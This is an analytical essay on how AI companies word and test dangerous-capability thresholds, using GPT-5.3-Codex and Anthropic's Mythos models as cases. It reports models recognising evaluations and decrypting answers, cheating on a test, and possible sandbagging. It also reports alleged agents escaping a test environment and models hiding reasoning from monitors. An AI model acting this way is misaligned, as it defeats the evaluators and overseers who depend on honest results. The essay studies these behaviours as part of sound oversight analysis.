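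Applying Google DeepMind's phrase about expected harm requires a forecast. The additional harm per year is roughly *N* × Δ*p* × *D*, where *N* is the number of groups that attempt an attack each year, Δ*p* is how much the model raises each group's chance of success, and *D* is the harm from one success. With 10 groups, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% and 100,000 deaths per success, the model adds 2,000 expected deaths a year. With one group, it adds 200. Testers can at best estimate Δ*p*, so the verdict may depend on *N* or *D*, which no test of the model can measure. The phrase does stay close to what people fear. OpenAI instead describes abilities, which are easier to test but may not match the danger as well.

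OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how a company can turn such phrases into test scores. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It assigned a benchmark to each skill. A model that fails any of the benchmarks is below High, but OpenAI does not consider passing all three sufficient proof that a model is High.

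The benchmarks use two methods to quantify what a model "can" do. OpenAI measures full attacks on simulated networks and counts a scenario as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. It measures consistency by testing the model on real flaws in web applications and scoring single attempts. Both choices make sense, since an attacker may need only one success but repeated failures can alert defenders. On consistency, the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 87% and fell short of High, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and passed.

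None of this tests the "reasonably hardened" part of the definition, because the simulated networks lack the defenses and monitoring that could stop a real attack. The classification also depends on the choice of benchmark. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. If OpenAI had used that set to represent "end-to-end" operations, GPT-5.3-Codex would presumably have stayed below High.

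In biology, the tests match the threshold's wording less closely. The threshold is about novices, but OpenAI's benchmarks compare the model's answers with those of experts. Every model scored below the median expert's 42% on a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols and above the median expert's 22.1% on a set about virology. Neither result measures how much a novice would gain. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway, so the question was less urgent.

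OpenAI also has two versions of the High cyber wording in force. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to comply with California law, describes the equivalent tier as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", a phrase that is absent from the 2025 wording. A model that helped only large criminal groups could therefore be High under the 2025 wording but below the equivalent tier in the Framework. A determination should specify which text it applies.

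### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, the wording of OpenAI's framework led the Midas Project, a watchdog group, to accuse the company of breaking the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. If that was right, OpenAI had violated its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

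Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said that the extra safeguards apply only to a model that also has *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in OpenAI's tests.

The disagreement comes from two columns of a table in OpenAI's framework. The safeguards column lists protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of any High cyber model, with no condition about autonomy. The risks column describes a model that could get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI thinks this autonomy condition also applies to the safeguards, and the Midas Project disagrees.

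The text gives OpenAI some support. The heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so it is reasonable to consider the risk when deciding whether they apply. A second table, on abilities OpenAI was still researching, lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any category. If that response did not depend on autonomy, OpenAI would also have owed a report for every model it treated as High in biology, which it seems unlikely to have intended.

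The stricter reading still looks more natural, because someone who wants to know which safeguards a High model needs will look in the safeguards column, where the requirement has no exception. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the framework came out, appears to use the stricter reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also objected that the documents did not look ambiguous.

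OpenAI announced its interpretation of the wording in the model's system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and that it would make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release.

OpenAI's reading also made the safeguards depend on an ability that the company could not measure well. It had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgment of internal experts. The same system card included some evidence that the model had this ability. OpenAI noted signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and a U.S. government testing center saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability,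 but for autonomy it relied on having no evidence of the ability.

The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to, because the framework lets OpenAI cite a model's lack of autonomy as one argument that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. On the stricter reading, OpenAI could have argued this in a formal report, with evidence and known limitations, for its Safety Advisory Group to assess. On its own reading, OpenAI owed no such report. It conceded that its existing monitoring, which reviewed the model's work only afterward, would not have been adequate for one.

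No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the accusation. In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a second Midas Project complaint in September, about risk assessments that OpenAI had promised to publish. The state did announce a formal investigation, but it concerned the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

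That investigation led to a lawsuit on November 15, announced in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and that the company missed or ignored the signs for weeks. The alleged events closely resemble the risk in the disputed table. But the models were experimental, so it is unclear whether safeguards for large-scale internal deployment would have covered them.

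### Trying every reasonable reading

Loose wording often does no harm. A simple procedure finds the cases where it does:

1. Before seeing the test results, write down every reasonable reading of each doubtful phrase. For a vague phrase, write down the strictest and the loosest boundary that a competent person would defend.
2. Classify the model under each reading, using the same evidence.
3. If the verdict is always the same, record this and leave the wording alone for now.
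4. If the verdicts differ, settle the meaning openly before relying on the result.

The idea resembles a philosophical account of vagueness called *supervaluationism*, on which a vague statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise. A person 2.1 meters tall is tall under any sensible cutoff, so we can call them tall without choosing one.

Applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, the procedure separates the harmless looseness from the harmful kind:

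| Question | Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do the High safeguards against misuse apply? | "Reasonably hardened" means lightly defended | Yes |
| | "Reasonably hardened" means well defended | Yes, because OpenAI could not rule the ability out |
| Do the safeguards against misalignment apply? | A High cyber rating is enough | Yes |
| | The model must also have long-range autonomy | No, if OpenAI is right that the model lacks it |

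The outcome for this release depended on how OpenAI resolved the ambiguity about autonomy, and the vagueness of "reasonably hardened" did not affect it. OpenAI's reading made it necessary to decide what counts as autonomy. The framework's definition includes successful social engineering "when needed", such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, so it is unclear whether a model that can work alone for days but cannot deceive people would qualify.

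Three ambiguous phrases with two readings each give eight possible combinations. If one reading of each phrase is simply stricter than the other, two classifications are enough, one using the strictest reading of every phrase and one using the loosest. The strictest readings might require lasting control of a whole network, which Tern never achieved. The loosest might count control of a single machine, in which case Tern's six footholds would be six takeovers.

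A company could list too few readings of the threshold, and a critic could add far-fetched ones. Larkfield can reduce both problems by giving the threshold to a few outside specialists who have not seen Tern's results and asking each to explain what it covers. A reading is reasonable if it fits the threshold's wording and stated purpose. The procedure cannot settle in advance how the threshold applies to unforeseen cases (its open texture), so Larkfield should repeat the procedure when Tern gets new tools or people start using Tern in unexpected ways.

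### Precise rules and broad standards

If loose wording causes trouble, a company could try to replace all of it with numbers. Lawyers call this the choice between rules, such as "do not exceed 50 km/h", and standards, such as "drive with care". Anyone can check the speed limit against a speedometer, but it allows a driver to do 49 on sheet ice. The standard covers the ice, but people will argue about what careful driving is.

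Anthropic's first policy had several precise rules, including a three-month deadline for evaluations. The company reported in its October 2024 review that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Nobody could have identified this lapse if Anthropic had only promised to test "regularly".

The same review shows how quickly precise rules go out of date. The 2023 policy named placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, and within about a year Anthropic had replaced them with tasks it considered better. The policy also called for a safety margin in testing to allow for a model trained at six times the scale, but this rule was less exact than the number made it look. Anthropic could not predict that far with confidence using its methods, so in one domain it used observation and rough predictions instead.

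Precise rules also encourage companies to game them. If a threshold depends on a particular test, the company has a reason to run that test in the way least likely to reveal the ability. Larkfield's limit of one attempt per network would be an example, since a criminal could try a hundred times. Larkfield could also stop improving Tern just short of the pass mark, even if the worrying ability does not begin at that mark.

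A more precise measure sometimes takes longer to give a result. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement can be met in two ways. The first is vague and requires "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is much more exact and requires the model to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI calls the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging indicator. A crossing can be confirmed by the second only after the acceleration has been under way for months.

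OpenAI usually combines the two. The published threshold is a standard, and OpenAI sets numerical marks for automated tests in advance. If a model stays under those marks, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is below the threshold. Otherwise the group may find that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research. This is probably better than relying on a number or on judgment alone, provided outsiders can see the marks and learn when OpenAI changes them.

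### How a new definition changes the verdict

Astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet in August 2006, although Pluto itself had not changed. Walton recounts that the older definition of a planet was a body that orbits a star, shines by reflected light and is larger than an asteroid. Pluto had counted as a planet since its discovery in 1930. Astronomers later found similar bodies, including Eris, which they believed was larger than Pluto. To be consistent, they had to either count Eris as a planet or stop counting Pluto as one.

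The International Astronomical Union considered defining a planet as a body that orbits the sun and is massive enough to become nearly round. This would have kept Pluto and added three planets, with at least twelve more candidates. The final version added a third condition, that a planet must have cleared the neighborhood around its orbit, which left eight planets. Of the union's more than 9,000 members, 424 voted. Within five days, more than 300 scientists had signed a petition against the result.

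Critics pointed out that many objects, including Pluto, cross Neptune's orbit, so Neptune might not have cleared its neighborhood either. To fix this, the astronomer Steven Soter proposed that a planet must account for more than 99% of the mass in its orbital zone. He added that the exact figure was not critical, because other cutoffs would sort the same bodies the same way. A precise cutoff is easy to defend when nothing falls near it, but AI companies will find theirs harder to defend because each new model is usually somewhat more capable than the last, and sooner or later one will land close to any cutoff they choose.

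Logic textbooks distinguish several kinds of definition. A *stipulative* definition assigns a meaning by decision, as when economists define a recession as two quarters of negative growth. A *précising* definition settles the borderline cases of a vague word already in use. Walton thinks the new definition of "planet" fits best as précising or theoretical (part of a scientific theory), or perhaps both. The new definition also did more than settle borderline cases, because it excluded Pluto, which most people had considered a clear case of a planet.

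The distinction helps test a company's claim that a new wording clarifies a threshold. A précising definition only makes the threshold more exact, so clear cases should stay on the same side of it. If one changes sides, the company has stipulated a new threshold under the old name.

Keeping the old name can mislead people even when the new definition is public. Walton and Macagno give the extreme example of a Leninist definition of "peace" as everything that helped Bolshevism expand, including war. In a milder case, "below the High threshold" can still reassure readers after the company has changed what High means.

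### Clarifying a threshold or moving it

OpenAI (2023) called its first framework "a living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its policy. Both companies should revise their thresholds as they learn more. The journalism site Obsolete, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accepts this but asks for a clear distinction between clarifying details and abandoning a promise. Five questions help to draw it:

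1. Does any model get a different verdict? Apply the old and new wordings to the current model and its predecessors. A clarification should affect only borderline cases.
2. Did the company already have test results for a model that benefits from the change?
3. Had anyone understood the old text in the new way beforehand? Earlier commentaries and the company's past conduct are evidence.
4. Is the reason for the change about the danger, or about the difficulty of complying?
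5. Can outsiders compare the old and new texts and find the reason for the change?

Even if a company is open about moving a threshold, it still has to argue that the new one is right. When astronomers redefined "planet", they could point to the discovery of Eris as a reason.

The table applies these questions to changes in the thresholds and in the promises attached to them.

| Date | Change | Assessment |
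|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six | Moved, since the late evaluations would have been on time under the new rule. Anthropic disclosed the lapse and argued that rushed tests are worse |
| March 2025 | Anthropic added a weapons threshold for help to moderately resourced state programs and split its AI research threshold in two | New lines, announced as clarifying which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
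| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its framework | Removed, openly and with reasons |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop | The threshold stayed put, but the safeguard became easier to meet in the month of its first use |
| February 2026 | OpenAI added the autonomy condition to its safeguards against misalignment | Presented as a clarification; changes the result for the model being released |
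| May 2026 | OpenAI's legal framework described High-level cyber uplift as help to "small organizations" | Narrower on its face; matters only for a model that helps larger groups alone |

Anthropic's 2026 changes to its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons raise the same questions.

The removal of persuasion was the clearest case of a change to the framework rather than a clarification. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

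The same 2025 revision split "model autonomy", which OpenAI had tracked as one category. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category but moved long-range autonomy to a list of abilities for further research, partly because its account of the risk was not mature enough. Abilities on that list, unlike tracked categories, need not be measurable. This change mattered in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex ten months later, because OpenAI's interpretation of its cyber safeguards depended on long-range autonomy.

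Judged by the five questions, the February note looks more like a change to the threshold definition than a clarification of it. The note changed the outcome for the model OpenAI was releasing, and OpenAI wrote it when it already had that model's results. At least one outside reader had apparently understood the old text in the stricter way. In OpenAI's favor, the looser reading fits the stated risk, and the company published the note instead of applying that reading silently.

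Anthropic had handled a similar problem differently in 2024. When it replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks, its policy could be read as also requiring a formal policy update. Anthropic considered the new test stronger, but still listed this among the times it had not met the full letter of its requirements. Outsiders have less reason to distrust an amendment when a company first accepts the stricter reading for its past conduct.

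In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete found that the company had dropped this promise by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to ASL-4, and the new policy did not include them. Anthropic discussed the change in a marked-up document on its website but did not highlight it in the main version history.

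Even a complete history of a threshold's wording would not show changes in the tests. OpenAI kept the text of its High cyber threshold the same from April 2025 through the GPT-5.3-Codex release, but it replaced one set of challenges and repeatedly added simulated attack scenarios. In OpenAI's published results, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8 of the 11 older scenarios (73%) and none of the four new ones, so its score on the full set was 53%. If harder scenarios are added and the pass mark isn't lowered, a model can fall below a threshold even though neither the model nor the wording has changed. Outsiders can make this calculation because OpenAI ran earlier models on the enlarged set and published the result for each scenario.

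## Showing that a model falls below the threshold

Once a company has settled what its threshold means, it has to support the individual premise, the claim that this model does not meet the description. To do so, it must argue from only a finite number of tests that the model lacks an ability. Researchers took the basic method from safety engineering.

### Inability arguments

Safety cases, like the ones Google DeepMind prepares for models that reach a misuse level, were first used in dangerous industries. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how AI developers use safety cases.

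*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a safety case for AI models based on an *inability argument*: the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The sketch supports this claim by listing dangerous abilities and offering evidence that the system lacks each one. The paper presents the sketch only as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

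Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute worked the idea out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Their template has four layers, and Larkfield's test of Tern fits them well:

1. *Risk model:* a criminal group uses Tern to take over a company's network.
2. *Proxy task:* Tern tries to take over a replica of such a network.
3. *Evaluation setting:* Tern has hacking tools, no trained refusals and one attempt per network.
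4. *Result:* Tern takes over none of the 20 networks.

A critic can attack the argument at any layer. If criminals would use Tern in a way that the risk model leaves out, careful work on the other three layers does not help.

Developers have since stopped relying only on the argument that their models lack a dangerous capability. Anthropic has largely given up this argument for known biological weapons, though it still makes it for novel ones. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company conservatively treats its recent models as having the capability for known weapons and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low.

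Anthropic's case on misalignment in its August Risk Report begins with the inability claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the other seven claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether the company's protections would limit the harm, so the case could still hold if the first claim is wrong. Outsiders can check such a case only as far as the company lets them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, although it redacted nothing.

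*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also stresses that safety engineers start a safety case early in development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. A single determination just before release covers very little of that time.

### Choosing tasks the model would have to manage

Nobody can safely test whether a model can help build a novel pathogen, so testers choose harmless tasks that stand in for parts of the work. The best task for a rule-out evaluation is one that any model past the threshold must be able to do. If a model fails a necessary step, it cannot complete the whole, though it may pass that step and still fail elsewhere. For example, an attacker needs a foothold before taking over a network, so if Tern had been unable to gain one, Larkfield could have ruled out takeovers without testing anything harder.

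When Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it listed one automated test for the novel-weapons threshold. For Mythos 5.1 it had two, both run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score higher. In the other, it predicts whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the model cannot have memorized the answers.

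Anthropic describes both tests as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient". The claim that they are necessary needs separate support, because a model's failure on these tests would rule out very little if a team could develop a novel weapon without designing sequences.

### Bringing out the model's best performance

Testers usually start by removing the model's refusals, as Larkfield did with Tern. Anthropic ran its red-teaming and its tests for known weapons on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, an earlier snapshot without the safeguards that make it decline harmful requests. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on risky biology tasks.

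Anthropic also suspects that the helpful-only version showed some scientific weaknesses more strongly than the released model does. Those weaknesses are Anthropic's main reason for placing the model below the threshold. The company saw similar weaknesses in the released model and considered the results still relevant, but conceded that the difference modestly reduced its confidence.

Testers also choose how much time and computing power to give the model. On the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million tokens of output from the next version cost $40. The threshold describes a team that might have millions of dollars, enough to pay for thousands of attempts.

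Anthropic also tried a more generous setting, with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Its score in the basic setting was therefore not the best it could do, and the second score may not have been either. A score that keeps rising as testers add effort is a sign of weak elicitation, and until it levels off, it is only a lower limit on the model's ability.

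### Setting the pass mark in advance

In a rule-out evaluation, the pass mark is the score at which a test stops being evidence of inability. A company that sets it beforehand cannot adjust it to suit the result. The mark should be low enough that a model past the threshold would almost certainly reach it. Anthropic calls its marks "benchmarks of notable capability" and published them with the results for Mythos 5.1:

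| Test | Threshold | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Known weapons | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Known weapons | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | Known weapons | All five criteria for all 10 pathogens | All five criteria for one pathogen |
| RNA prediction and design | Novel weapons | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above the mark on both scores |
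| Viral shell prediction | Novel weapons | Score of a standard protein model | Above the mark |

The mark for the DNA test is too high for a score below it to rule anything out. A model that met every criterion for nine pathogens would still fall short of what Anthropic calls "low concern". Anthropic also doubts the test's grading, which can reject workable designs and accept ones that would not work, and it plans to retire the test.

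Mythos 5.1 passed both tests for novel weapons, so these tests could no longer support a finding that the model was below the threshold. Passing them does not show that the model crossed it, since neither of the skills they test is enough to build a weapon.

### What a run of failures proves

When a model does fail every trial, a short calculation gives the strength of the evidence. Suppose the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt. It then fails *n* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run with no successes has only a 5% chance:

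(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 30 trials, 3/*n* is a good approximation. Larkfield's 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 14%. If Tern's true rate were higher than this bound, it would fail all 20 trials less than one time in 20. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

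Even a low bound on the success rate can leave a danger, because attackers can try again. At a success rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Suppose Larkfield wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an attacker with *k* attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding. It needs a bound *p* that satisfies (1 − *p*)ᵏ = 0.9, which takes *k* × ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 trials, or about 28 times *k*. For one attempt, that is the 29 networks Larkfield should have built, and for 100 attempts it is more than 2,800.

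The trials also have to be independent, and the replicas have to resemble the real targets. If Larkfield attacked a single network 20 times, it would learn mostly about that network. If all 20 replicas had the same design, one missing skill could explain every failure, and the failures would provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than 20.

Running more trials cannot fix a test that is too narrow. The bound applies only to Tern with the tools it had, on networks like the replicas. With better hacking software, or with several copies working together, Tern would have a different success rate, and Larkfield's trials put no upper limit on that rate.

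### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Tests on a computer don't show how much a model helps a person at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to work on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could also use AI. That half had the leading models of the time, running without safety classifiers.

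The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (rate ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The result is also far from proof that the models made no difference. At the top of that interval, AI would raise the success rate from about 7% to about 17%. The trial could not narrow the interval because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

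Some other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62.

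The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell below the threshold if the threshold's "meaningful" uplift is a tenfold increase in novices' success, but it doesn't show whether they did if a doubling is enough.

The result applies to the models participants used, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The result also applies to novices with four hours of training in using AI, 40% of whom never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, or of what models can do with additional tools. The trial provides very little evidence about Mythos 5.2, which came out more than a year later, and none about the novel-weapons threshold, which concerns well-resourced teams of trained scientists.

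Such trials also seldom finish in time to inform the release of a new model. Anthropic had to choose safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but the results appeared in February 2026. A company can still use such a trial to check its past judgments.

### Expert judgment after the tests saturate

A test is *saturated* when models do so well on it that it can no longer show that one of them lacks the ability being tested. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not set a limit without building harder ones. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on earlier trends, a small amount of information from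 Anthropic and the mistakes it had seen the model make, such as poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

For the next model, METR (2026) relied primarily on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests of its own. In its assessment of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. As tests saturate, outside evaluators depend more on the company's account of its model.

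A company can also seek expert judgment from its own staff, as Anthropic did when it surveyed employees about Claude Opus 4.6. For the biological finding on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that it offered rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

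The top rating is worded much like the novel-weapons threshold, so these scores are more direct evidence about that threshold than the RNA test is. But the scores are few and inconsistent, as the chemists' ratings show.

The scores are less informative than the reasons the experts gave. They found that the model rarely produced new ideas and tended to arrive at the same design however they prompted it. It built on weak questions instead of challenging them, presented guesses about yields and doses as firm figures, and sometimes misreported what published studies had found. A team would need a specialist to catch these errors, so the errors support the claim that the model cannot replace one.

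One exercise produced contrary evidence. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of the plant-disease specialists from those of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, Anthropic's partner in the exercise, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. The plant-disease specialists still had a small advantage because they noticed technical details that the model had missed.

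The exercise is evidence that Mythos 5.1 can substitute for ordinary specialists on a defensive problem. The threshold is higher, since it concerns world-leading experts and every step to a working weapon. But the result still suggests that the model is closer to the threshold, and anyone arguing fairly that it falls below has to weigh the result against the list of weaknesses.

Experts can make their judgment easier to check by writing down before the exercise what would change it. For example, they could agree that the model has crossed the threshold if two independent specialists call one of its designs both new and workable. Without such a standard, an expert can always find some remaining weakness and call it decisive.

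### The finding on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and again concluded that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. In an exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from their estimate of 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

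If anything, these figures point toward the model crossing the threshold. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the estimate implies that the model made the teams about seven times as fast.

Anthropic's case that the model is still below the threshold depends on the quality of the work. No team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team that already had expertise in such viruses. The model cited studies that were only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter.

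The feasibility scores may understate what the model can do. The teams had significant practical problems, which Anthropic noted may have come from particular products and tools rather than the model itself. If so, the scores partly measure software that a determined team could replace.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, agrees with the finding because the model is only a modest improvement and unlikely to have crossed the threshold. But he complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what higher score would have changed the finding. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

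His doubt is reasonable, because much of Anthropic's argument relies on comparing each new model with the one before. The company finds roughly the same weaknesses in both and concludes that the new model is also below the threshold. That works if the weaknesses fade gradually, but someone could find a way around them between releases with better prompts or software. Anthropic's testers had already found that such improvements reduced some of Mythos 5.1's failures, although the gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained. Testing directly for the disqualifying weaknesses whenever tools improve would give earlier warning than another comparison at the next release.

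### When the score hides the ability

Even a skilled tester can get a misleadingly low score if the model behaves differently in a test. Models can recognize some tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Decrypting the answers inflates the score, but a model that can identify a test could also deliberately do worse on it.

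Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. Anthropic uses tools that interpret a model's internal activity to look for signs that it thinks it is being tested. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts from one audit, a grader linked such signs to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The company gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behavior, an omission that *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes. Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough to measure the effect, because Anthropic found cases where Mythos 5.1 apparently took a situation for a test and never mentioned it.

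A simple experiment can measure the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task built to tempt models into cheating. The rate dropped to 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one task, and it concerns cheating rather than skill. But testers can use the same method for dangerous abilities by running each task with and without hints that it is a test. If recognizing a test lowers a model's scores, the two versions will give different results.

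A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This is harder to detect because a model that sandbags well looks just like a weak one. Anthropic searched 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging, 500 from its automated tests for known weapons and 300 from cyber tests. An AI grader rated every transcript at 1 out of 10 or lower for signs of it.

By the same formula as before, no cases in 800 gives an upper bound of about 0.4%. This assumes the grader detects every case. If it detected only half, the bound would double, and there would be no bound for sandbagging that leaves no visible trace. Mythos 5.1 is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks unnoticed. The audit also left out the tests for novel weapons and the expert red-teaming, which the finding about the novel-weapons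 threshold depends on.

Sandbagging would most likely show up as an unexplained gap in a model's performance. A model might do well on harmless biology but badly on equally difficult dangerous biology, or its score might jump after a little extra training. Anthropic investigated a smaller anomaly when Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on two versions of the viral-shell test. It examined how the models had worked, found that they had handled misleading training data differently, and concluded that Mythos 5.1's lower scores did not reflect a loss of relevant ability.

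The original scores cannot reflect tools that appear after release. In the novice trial, the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues note that specialized systems such as Biomni Lab have since significantly reduced errors in sequence analysis and laboratory protocols. The first sign of such a change may be a customer who gets a result that the testers could not. A company can look for these changes by monitoring how people use the model and repeating its tests when a major new tool appears. If someone later publishes a better hacking toolkit, Larkfield should give it to Tern and repeat the test on the 20 networks.

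## Deciding models that sit near the line

Larkfield has its score of zero out of 20 but still has to choose safeguards for Tern. Tern is a borderline model, and there are two possible reasons why.

Tern may be able to take over one network in ten, but Larkfield has built too few networks to find out. Everyone agrees on what a takeover is, but they don't know how often Tern can achieve one, and more trials would show that.

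Or suppose Larkfield has run 5,000 attacks and knows exactly what Tern does. A third of the attacks end with Tern reading an executive's email for an hour, and the testers still disagree about whether that is a takeover because the word is vague.

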